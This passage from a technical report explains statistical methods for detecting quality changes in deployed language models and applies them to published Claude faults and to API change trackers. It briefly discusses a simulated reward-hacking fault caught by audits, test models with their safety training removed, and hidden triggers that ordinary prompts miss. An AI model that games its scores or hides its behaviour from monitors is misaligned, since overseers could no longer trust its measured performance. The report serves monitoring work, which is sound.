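| 3 | 22 | 4.06 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 23 | 2.73 | 11 |
| 5 | 21 | 6.03 | 69 |

To decide when the wealth is large enough for an alarm, the operator can use an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If nothing has changed,

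P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which happens on day 5 in the table. The inequality holds because no stopping rule can raise the average final wealth in a fair game above 1. If a gambler who stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20 had more than a 5% probability of getting there, the average would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1.

The gambler's wealth is an example of a test martingale, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if nothing has changed, has an expected next value equal to its current value. An e-process is more general. It also never becomes negative, but its expected value only has to be at most 1 whenever the operator stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the scores. Statisticians use e-processes when "nothing has changed" covers many possibilities, such as every pass rate of at least 56%.

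The gambler may change the stake from task to task, as long as each stake is set before the result is known. An operator can therefore adapt the test to the scores so far, which the fixed plans described earlier do not allow. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to auditors who choose which groups of cases to examine as they go.

The bet doesn't require scores with a particular distribution, but the model's chance of passing the next task must still be 56% given all earlier results. The shared daily shifts described earlier break this condition, because the morning's results help to predict the afternoon's. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected wealth grows by about 20% a day even though nothing lasting has changed, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

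Betting once a day, on that day's pass rate, solves this problem if the shifts are independent from day to day. But it detects drops more slowly, because the gambler must keep λ below about 2.27 to avoid losing everything on a day with 50 passes. After a 10-point drop, the wealth takes about 15 days to grow from 1 to 20, compared with three days if the gambler bets on every task.

### Confidence sequences

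An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true pass rate at one sample size chosen in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this guarantee may fail if the results determine when the test stops. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every result, and there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true pass rate.

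*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, divides the permitted error δ among all sample sizes. Size n receives δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The interval at size n extends √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n)) on either side of the observed average.

The next table compares this recipe with two intervals for a single sample size. Hoeffding's interval is valid for any scores between 0 and 1. The normal interval uses the running example's standard deviation. The figures are 95% margins on either side of the average, in percentage points.

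| Tasks | Normal interval | Hoeffding's interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (one week) | 5.2 | 7.3 | 15.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| 18,250 (one year) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

At 1,000 tasks, the confidence sequence is 2.2 times as wide as Hoeffding's interval and about three times as wide as the normal one.

The simple recipe causes part of this extra width. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) compared a betting-based confidence sequence to normal bounds corrected for repeated looks. The betting version was narrower at every sample size they tried.

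One of their corrections halved the permitted error at each new look. This cancelled the benefit of the extra data, so the bound stopped narrowing. With one look a day in the running example, such an interval would never become much narrower than 8 points on either side.

Confidence sequences can still save work by letting evaluation stop early in clear cases. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used them to decide which of 395 language models ranked in the top three on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation because most models were far from the top three.

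### Alarms for harmful changes only

Podkopaev and Ramdas, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, wanted a monitor that would ignore harmless changes. Incoming data can change a great deal without making a model less accurate. They therefore test the model's risk, which is its average loss on some chosen measure, such as its error rate. With R_S as the original risk, R_T as the risk after deployment and ε as the tolerance, the test raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that

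R_T > R_S + ε

The procedure has three steps:

1. Before deployment, use a labelled sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on the original risk.
2. After each new labelled result or batch, calculate a lower bound on the current risk from a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The losses must have known upper and lower limits, and the operator must eventually learn the correct answers.

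Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it corrupted ones in batches of 50. They set the tolerance at a 10-point increase in the error rate and ran each condition 50 times. Performance did not decline on clean images. Of the corruptions they tried, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it was perhaps the mildest change to the human eye.

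They also examined conformal test martingales, which measure evidence against the assumption that all the data come from one unchanging distribution. The martingales behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drift. The martingales could not detect a harmful change that was present from the first observation, because the distribution did not change after that.

A tolerance makes the test much slower. Suppose the operator in the running example has a baseline of 1,400 tasks, and the pass rate is 10 points lower from the first day of monitoring. The upper bound on the original failure rate is about 2.6 points above the measured value. If the lower bound is three standard errors below the current average, the test takes about eight days to detect the drop with no tolerance and about 77 days with a 5-point tolerance.

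Late changes take even longer to detect if the risk can vary over time, because the test then uses the average risk since deployment. This average has the same weakness as the ever-growing window described earlier. After a year without a change, a 10-point drop would have to last another year before the average fell by 5 points.

Heinrichs avoids this by estimating the current quality from a smooth curve through recent scores. His rule raises an alarm when the curve differs from the baseline by more than the tolerable deviation Δ plus a margin for noise. It responds to improvements as well as declines, since an unexplained improvement may also deserve investigation.

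Heinrichs's margin allows for correlation between scores by using the long-run variance, which adds the covariances between scores at all distances in time. In the earlier example of correlated days, this widens the margin by 22%.

Heinrichs's guarantee is weaker in other ways. It limits the chance of a false alarm only over a planned lifespan and only approximately, though the approximation improves as data accumulate. The proof also assumes that quality changes smoothly, although Heinrichs reports that the method still works when quality changes abruptly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee requires no end date or minimum amount of data, but it assumes independent observations.

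### Two kinds of guarantee

A lifetime guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5%, while a run-length guarantee limits how often false alarms occur, for example to one every 740 days on average.

A lifetime guarantee makes later changes harder to detect. The chances of a first false alarm on each day must add up to at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Later days therefore get smaller and smaller shares of that 5%, so an alarm on those days requires stronger evidence.

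Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe this in terms of bets. Suppose a new gambler starts each day, and the gamblers' starting amounts add up to 1. The gambler who starts on day j might receive 1/(j(j + 1)). If the change comes on day j, that gambler must grow this amount to 20 before the alarm. With the bet from the running example, the logarithm of the wealth rises by about 1 a day after a 10-point drop, so the delay is about ln(20j(j + 1)) days.

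In an e-detector, every new gambler instead starts with a full unit of wealth. If one gambler starts each day and they all place the same bet, their total wealth follows the Shiryaev–Roberts formula from the previous section, with the bet's daily multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule requires known pass rates before and after the change. Shin and colleagues extended it to cases where the operator knows, for example, only the range of the scores and their average before the change.

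As with the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, an alarm threshold of 740 gives an average run length of at least 740 days.

The next table compares the approximate delays for a 10-point drop.

| Day of the change | Lifetime guarantee of 5% | E-detector, run length of at least 740 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 days | 7 days |
| 30 | 10 days | 7 days |
| 365 | 15 days | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 17 days | 7 days |

For a 4-point drop after a year, with bets tuned to a drop of that size, the delays are about 92 and 41 days. A lifetime guarantee makes more sense for a short trial or a public accusation, where one false alarm could do lasting harm. For a monitor that runs for years, a run-length guarantee is usually more practical, because the operator can investigate each alarm and restart.

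Shin and colleagues also define a CUSUM version, which uses the wealth of the richest gambler instead of the total. At the same threshold, it never raises an alarm earlier than the version that uses the total. They therefore recommend the total when the operator lacks the data to set a lower threshold for CUSUM.

They illustrated the method with the point margins of basketball's Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and required an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or about 12 regular seasons. Starting from the team's poor 2010–11 results, the e-detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

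Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test can gain a run-length guarantee by using Lorden's method, which starts a new test at every observation. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method. For the kind of harmful changes Podkopaev and Ramdas studied, its expected detection delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger.

### Applications to language models

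*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares an old and a new version of a model by betting. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from past scores how to bet on the next pair of scores. To allow a tolerance ε, the test divides the wealth accumulated from the bets by e^ε after every pair, so the wealth tends to grow only if the versions differ by more than ε.

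Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the altered versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

The test also distinguished Llama 3 from a model that was much better at translation in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples, but the difference was large, with the translation score rising from 0.17 to 0.30. An outside monitor could use this method only if it had saved the old version's answers before the provider replaced that version. The test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts don't activate.

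Many companies score their products with a second language model, called a judge. If the judge changes, the scores can fall even though the product is the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with 200 anchors, fixed answers that people have already rated. After every fifth product answer, the current judge rescores one anchor. A change in the product can't affect these scores, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings suggests that the judge has changed.

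Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash after 300 of 1,200 answers. The table compares three tests of the anchor scores over 60 runs. In each cell, the first figure is for a dataset of assistant answers and the second for a dataset of summaries.

| Test | False alarms with no change | Judge change detected | Median delay, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 498 / 555 |
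| Page–Hinkley, calibrated | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 555 / 550 |
| Rolling window at the 5% level | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |

The rolling test detected changes quickly only because it raised alarms so easily. It is also a weak baseline, because Li ran it at the 5% level after every anchor score without raising the threshold to account for repeated testing. The Page–Hinkley test is a fairer comparison, because Li set its threshold using 60 separate runs that contained no change.

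The e-process clearly did better on this change, but the experiment's design suited it. The judge changed after only 60 anchor scores, so the experiment did not test how well a monitor with a lifetime guarantee detects a late change.

Li also ran a test for declines in the product and combined it with the anchor test to decide what had changed. The combined rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within a set number of answers after it. Li then gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt. With a limit of 50 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. Raising the limit to 300 reduced these errors to 10 runs on the assistant answers and to none on the summaries. Waiting longer makes the attribution more accurate but delays it when the product is the cause.

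The same kind of test can check whether a company's offline evaluations still predict how its releases perform in use. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a company that releases updates based on offline scores and audits some of them afterwards. The simulated fault was reward hacking, where a system earns good scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure. With an audit rate of 40%, the test detected the fault in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 evaluation periods. The simulation assumed that the normal relationship between scores and outcomes was known, but a real company would have to estimate it.

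For streams of text, the operator may not know in advance what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns this as it runs. Before each new text arrives, the monitor selects a feature predicted to be more common after the change. It then compares the feature's value in the new text with its average in a sample from before the change. In one version, a language model proposes the features in words, which also helps to explain an alarm.

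On three datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, the learning monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. However, their alarms show only that the texts have changed, not that quality has fallen.

Zhou and colleagues' proof applies as the earlier sample becomes very large, but samples of 30 controlled the run length well in their experiments. An unlucky sample could still cause many false alarms, as with any estimated baseline. This risk would be serious for a pass rate, because a baseline estimated from 30 tasks in the running example has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

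### Monitoring without correct answers

All the tests of risk above need correct answers, which are often missing for live traffic. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, NeurIPS 2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates probable large errors from small ones, then track the share of new inputs whose estimated error is above it. The alarm follows Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, with extra margins for the second model's mistakes.

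The second model doesn't have to be very accurate. In experiments on four datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the cut-off still caught 40 to 90% of the large errors. After the data changed, false alarms usually made up less than a quarter of the flagged cases but sometimes reached 40%.

The lifetime guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that inputs the second model wrongly flags don't make up a larger share of traffic after deployment than before. A new type of easy input that the second model rates as difficult could violate this assumption. A more basic limitation for this report's problem is that the second model receives only the inputs. If a provider replaces the deployed model while users keep sending the same kinds of requests, the estimated errors stay the same and the monitor raises no alarm.

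Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models to detect failures. Their method, D3M, had few false positives when the data changed without harming performance. They also tested it on a large hospital dataset. D3M relies on harmful changes making the models disagree more, so it could miss a failure in which they all make the same mistake.

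Other measures used when correct answers are unavailable can hold steady or improve while accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tracked the coherence and stability of models' replies during long conversations. As accuracy fell, the replies became more alike and stayed coherent from one to the next, so a monitor set to detect a fall in coherence or stability would have missed the loss of accuracy.

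## How have monitors fared against real changes in deployed models?

Anthropic has published the causes and dates of two groups of faults that made Claude worse, one in the summer of 2025 and one in the spring of 2026. The dates let us calculate how long a monitor would have needed to detect each fault. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults at first, and users' complaints led its engineers to the causes.

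### Three server faults in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes three faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4, from 5 August to 4 September | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Misconfigured servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
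| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, 25 August to 4 September; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share. It peaked at 16% during the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no system for linking them to recent server changes and did not immediately make the connection.

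If a fault affects a share s of requests and lowers the pass rate on them by d points, the overall pass rate falls by s × d. The number of tasks needed to detect the fall grows as 1/s², so a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes a hundred times as many tasks to detect. The next table assumes a 20-point drop on the affected requests for illustration, because Anthropic did not publish the size of the drop. The last two columns use the running example, with c = 3 and an exact baseline.

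| Share of requests affected | Fall in the overall pass rate | Tasks for even odds of an alarm | Time at 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 55 | 1 day |
| 16% (worst hour) | 3.2 points | 2,160 | 43 days |
| 0.8% (first weeks) | 0.16 points | 865,000 | 47 years |

A monitor with 50 tasks a day therefore had no realistic chance of detecting the routing error in the error's first three weeks, and its chances in the final week were poor. Even if the share of affected requests had stayed at 16% all that week, the 7-day pass rate would have fallen by only 1.2 standard errors, and a test at c = 1.96 would have detected the fall about 23% of the time. A monitor with 1,500 tasks a day could have had a 50% chance of detecting the error within a day and a half, provided that conditions didn't shift all its scores at once.

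The share of requests affected also depended on the service used to reach the model. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also sells access to Claude, the routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI less than 0.0004%. A monitor using either service would have measured almost no drop in quality from the error. But an operator who ran the same tasks through Anthropic's API and Bedrock could have used Bedrock as a control.

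About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. The fault was severe for some users and absent for most, which helps to explain why their reports disagreed. Sticky routing could also make a monitor's results erratic. If an operator sent a whole day's tasks through one connection and the stickiness applied to all of them, the monitor would record no fault on most days and the full 20-point drop on a few.

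### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a stray Thai character may get an error message, correct the line and still pass the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. And each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

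The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce because it came and went with unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had already fixed the underlying problem.

A test for a specific symptom can be far more sensitive than a pass rate. Suppose a fault puts Thai or Chinese characters into 1% of English answers, and a healthy model almost never produces them. A monitor that looks for these characters has a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted answer among 298, which takes six days at 50 answers a day. A monitor that tracks the pass rate would need about 70,000 tasks, or nearly four years, for a 50% chance of an alarm, even if every corrupted answer failed. It takes longer because the extra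 failures are hard to distinguish from the many ordinary ones. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, but such a check finds only symptoms that someone thought to look for.

Anthropic also promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, found it striking that the remedies relied on evaluations instead of unit tests, which check a single piece of code against a known answer. His criticism is strong for the compiler bug. The faulty operation was supposed to find the most probable tokens, so engineers could compare its output with an exact calculation instead of inferring a fault from thousands of noisy answers. The criticism is weaker for a routing error, because every server may work correctly on its own.

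### Three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The second group of faults were in the harness. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems users saw depended on when they used Claude Code and which features they used. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected two related products but not the API. The last two columns of the table show what a monitor running 50 tasks a day could have collected while each change was in effect.

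| Change | Dates | Tasks at 50 a day | Smallest drop with even odds at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 1,700 | 3.6 points |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 750 | 5.4 points |
| Instruction to write less, added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 200 | 10.5 points |

The first change was a deliberate switch of the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort had lowered intelligence only slightly. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, but most users kept the new default, and some complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. A monitor could have detected the change only if it used the default setting. A monitor fixed at high effort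 to keep conditions constant would have measured a setting that most users no longer used.

The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn, and the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its choices. Ordinary benchmark tasks run from start to finish without an hour's break, so they never trigger this bug. However many of them a monitor ran, it would have missed the bug unless it also included tasks that stopped for more than an hour and then resumed.

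This bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic also made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again, with access to all the relevant code repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. Code review has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on how often a fault occurs. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner. A monitor that recorded costs in resumed sessions might therefore have detected the bug before one that recorded only passes and failures.

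### Four days with a faulty prompt

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

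The change lasted four days, long enough for 200 tasks in the running example. The standard error of the pass rate over 200 tasks is 0.496/√200, or about 3.5 points. If "3%" means 3 percentage points, the model would have passed about 106 of the 200 tasks instead of 112, but the count typically varies by 7 through chance. A test at c = 1.96 would have had about a 13% chance of detecting this drop. A test at c = 3 would have needed 615 tasks a day to have a 50% chance of detecting it.

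Opus 4.7 posed a further problem for monitoring because the instruction arrived on the same day as the model, leaving no scores from before the fault. A baseline drawn from the first 14 days after release would have included four days with the fault and been about 0.9 points too low. The model would then have appeared to improve slightly once Anthropic removed the instruction.

Anthropic had an easier statistical problem than any outside monitor, because it knew which versions to compare and could run them side by side. In the running example, detecting a 3-point drop with 80% power in a single test at c = 1.96 takes about 4,300 tasks with each prompt, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. A company can run that many before release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release risky changes gradually. More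 of its staff will also use the public version of Claude Code.

### What users and trackers could tell

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. At first, the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

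Anthropic credited people who had sent reports through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Such examples avoid the noise that affects average scores, and engineers can repeat them, which they can't do with a general complaint that Claude seems worse. If a session goes wrong every time someone resumes it after an hour, a few attempts will show that something is broken.

MarginLab's tracker was running at the time, and the Hacker News commenter quoted earlier noted in April that it showed "Nominal". The significance of this status depends on the date, because only 30-day windows ending between about 2 and 7 April consisted entirely of days when medium effort was the default. If the tracker used the default setting, a "Nominal" monthly result on those days would be fairly good evidence against a 4-point drop on its coding tasks, because such a drop would have crossed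 MarginLab's published monthly threshold about 90% of the time. It would provide almost no evidence about resumed sessions.

These incidents are also a selected sample, because they include only faults that Anthropic found, understood and chose to publish. When critics questioned the company's openness, it told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the specific technical causes in full. Outsiders can't check whether other faults went untraced, so the incidents can show that monitors miss real changes but not how often.

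### A dip in GardenBench

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on GardenBench dipped shortly before OpenAI announced a change to the model. GardenBench has 11 suites of everyday tasks, such as decoding ciphers, identifying birds and reading transit maps. In a trial that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran from 20 to 28 July 2026, the model's score peaked at almost 75% on 26 July and dropped slightly the next day. OpenAI announced the change on X on 29 July, and the paper describes the alterations as enhancements.

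The paper reports no significance test for the fall, but its other results allow a rough one. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy varied widely between suites (in August it averaged 95% on ciphers but 11% on photographs of bookshelves), which reduces the noise in the overall score. Based on its accuracy in each suite, the standard error is about 3.2 points for one day's score and about 4.6 points for the difference between two days, so a fall would have to reach about 9 points to be significant at the 5% level. The true noise is probably lower because the questions stay the same, but a fall that the paper calls slight is unlikely to pass even a less demanding test.

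Measuring the dip from the best day weakens the evidence further. If an unchanged model is scored on nine days, its highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors above its true level on average, so the next day's score will usually be lower. With a standard error of 3.2 points, the expected fall is about 5 points, so a slight dip is about what we would expect even if the model had not changed.

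Cohere's Command A+ also fell between 26 and 27 July, from above two other models to below both, although the paper mentions no change to it. Two models from different companies could fall together by chance or because of a problem in the monitor. The trial ended on 28 July, so it produced no scores after OpenAI's announcement. If the tests were the same in August, GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 73% over that later period shows no sign of a lasting decline.

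OpenAI's announcement confirms that the model changed, but not that the change caused the dip. A better test would have compared a week of scores from before the change with a week of scores from after it. With seven runs in each week, a gap of about 3.4 points would have been significant at the 5% level.

A larger fall in a model's GardenBench score could mean that the model had become more talkative or its servers slower. Either change might matter to users, but neither is a loss of knowledge or reasoning. The monitor marks a correct answer wrong if it contains any extra text, and counts a response that takes more than five minutes as a failure. Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of tasks.

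### Watching token probabilities

Some monitors record token probabilities instead of scoring answers. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers contain much more information about the model than a pass or a fail. If the probability of a token falls from 40% to 30%, the recorded value changes even if the answer doesn't.

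The monitor in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mentioned earlier, sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in return. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different probabilities each time, so the method compares averages:

1. Collect several responses from each of two periods.
2. Average the log probability of each token within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences to get a single number, S.
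4. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times to see how large S becomes by chance.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made each version by training a model further, adding random noise to its weights, or setting some of its weights to zero. The next table compares the method with two other methods. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

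| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The algebra questions cost more than 2,000 times as much as the log probabilities. The log probabilities' advantage in accuracy is less certain, since the 95% intervals around the two AUC values overlap considerably. They were much more sensitive to some kinds of change, though. They reliably revealed the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and the longer answers only when one in two was. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a common form of training that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

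### From a laboratory test to live alarms

A good AUC doesn't guarantee a usable false-alarm rate. Checking 189 endpoints (the separate addresses at which providers offer models) every hour takes 4,536 tests a day. At the 5% level, about 227 would raise a false alarm. For live monitoring, the researchers therefore used a much stricter rule. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They raised an alarm only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

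This rule should trigger an alarm within about a day of a large, abrupt change, by which time all 24 of the latest responses come from after the change. It could miss a gradual change, because neighbouring days would never differ much. Like a pass rate, the average also moves less when a fault affects only some requests. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, about four of the 24 responses would be affected, and the average would move only 16% as far as it would if every response were affected.

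The 37 suspected changes came from 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The researchers had no independent record of what had really changed, so nobody knows how many alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

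Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, compared with about six expected at the average rate. This is good evidence that these endpoints were more stable than most, but it covers only the API and changes large enough for the rule to detect. Anthropic was not among the ten providers, so the data can't show whether the method would have caught Anthropic's faults.

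A provider can also make the method unusable, intentionally or not. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which blocked single-token requests.

### Detecting changes from tokens alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature 0, the rounding errors described earlier decide between the tied tokens, so the answer varies from run to run. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same answer.

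The monitor finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. It then runs five of them 50 times each as a baseline, and three times each at every later check. Suppose each prompt has two equally likely answers. An unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row with probability 1/4, so this happens for all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand. It happens at every check if a change has made the model always give the same answer to each prompt.

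In tests on altered versions of nine small open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest alternative that also used only output tokens reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Using log probabilities is cheaper where providers supply them, but border inputs are more widely available. The researchers found at least one on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. They could not use the method on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

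Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four more. This rule filters out brief disturbances, but it also misses short faults and adds at least three days to the detection delay. They found eight changes, or about 2.4 a year per endpoint, which is nearly three times the rate found with log probabilities. The difference doesn't show that changes had become more common, because this study used different alarm rules and some of the cheapest endpoints available.

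The provider Together AI documented the cause of one of the eight changes in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026, it began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other changes, to the same DeepSeek model at two other providers, may have been part of a similar replacement that Together AI had announced six days earlier. The confirmed case is better evidence than the timing of GardenBench's dip because the monitor detected a clear, lasting difference and the changelog lists a replacement large enough to cause it.

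### A change is not necessarily a decline

Operators cannot use these methods to determine whether a change made a model's answers worse. In the confirmed change, the new Mistral model is larger and more recent than the old one, so many users may have received better answers. Another alarm, on an endpoint of the provider Chutes, probably came from a superficial change in how the system converts text to tokens. The tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. New hardware or software can also alter the probabilities without noticeably affecting quality.

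Researchers reproducing an experiment, or developers who have tested their product on one version of a model, may want to know about any change. Finding out whether a model has become worse still requires scored tasks. LiveNerf recorded output length, but a change in length alone also doesn't show whether the model has become worse.

An operator can still use a cheap change detector to decide when to run scored tasks, and the saving can be large. The running example uses 50 tasks a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose the operator instead runs half of them once as a baseline and saves the other half until the detector raises an alarm. Comparing the two halves gives a 50% chance of detecting a 2.2-point drop at c = 3 as soon as the operator has run the second half. A daily monitor would need about three months after the drop to do the same, even with an exact baseline. The saved half covers one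 alarm a year, which would often be enough with an average of 0.86 suspected changes a year.

But this plan fails if the detector misses the change. A monitor that sends one letter to the API would have missed all three of the Claude Code faults in spring 2026. It would also miss a fault that appears only in long answers or long conversations. An operator who relies on such a detector should therefore still run a smaller set of scored tasks regularly, through the product that people use.

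### Reassuring measures during a collapse

As the previous section explained, some of the measures that operators use when correct answers are unavailable can look healthy while accuracy falls.

The evidence comes from *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, by Ali Şenol of Tarsus University. The paper examines how models cope with long conversations, not how a provider's changes affect them. In each 100-turn conversation, the model had to track something that kept changing, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. A program calculated the correct answer at every turn. The next table gives GPT-4o-mini's results on a scale from 0 to 1.

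| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: similar wording across repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence: few contradictions between reasoning steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency: same final answer across repeated replies | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Stability rose while accuracy fell sharply. Coherence and consistency fell much less than accuracy, and consistency rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved. This is probably because a model that has recorded the wrong stock level can reason correctly from it and reach the same wrong answer every time.

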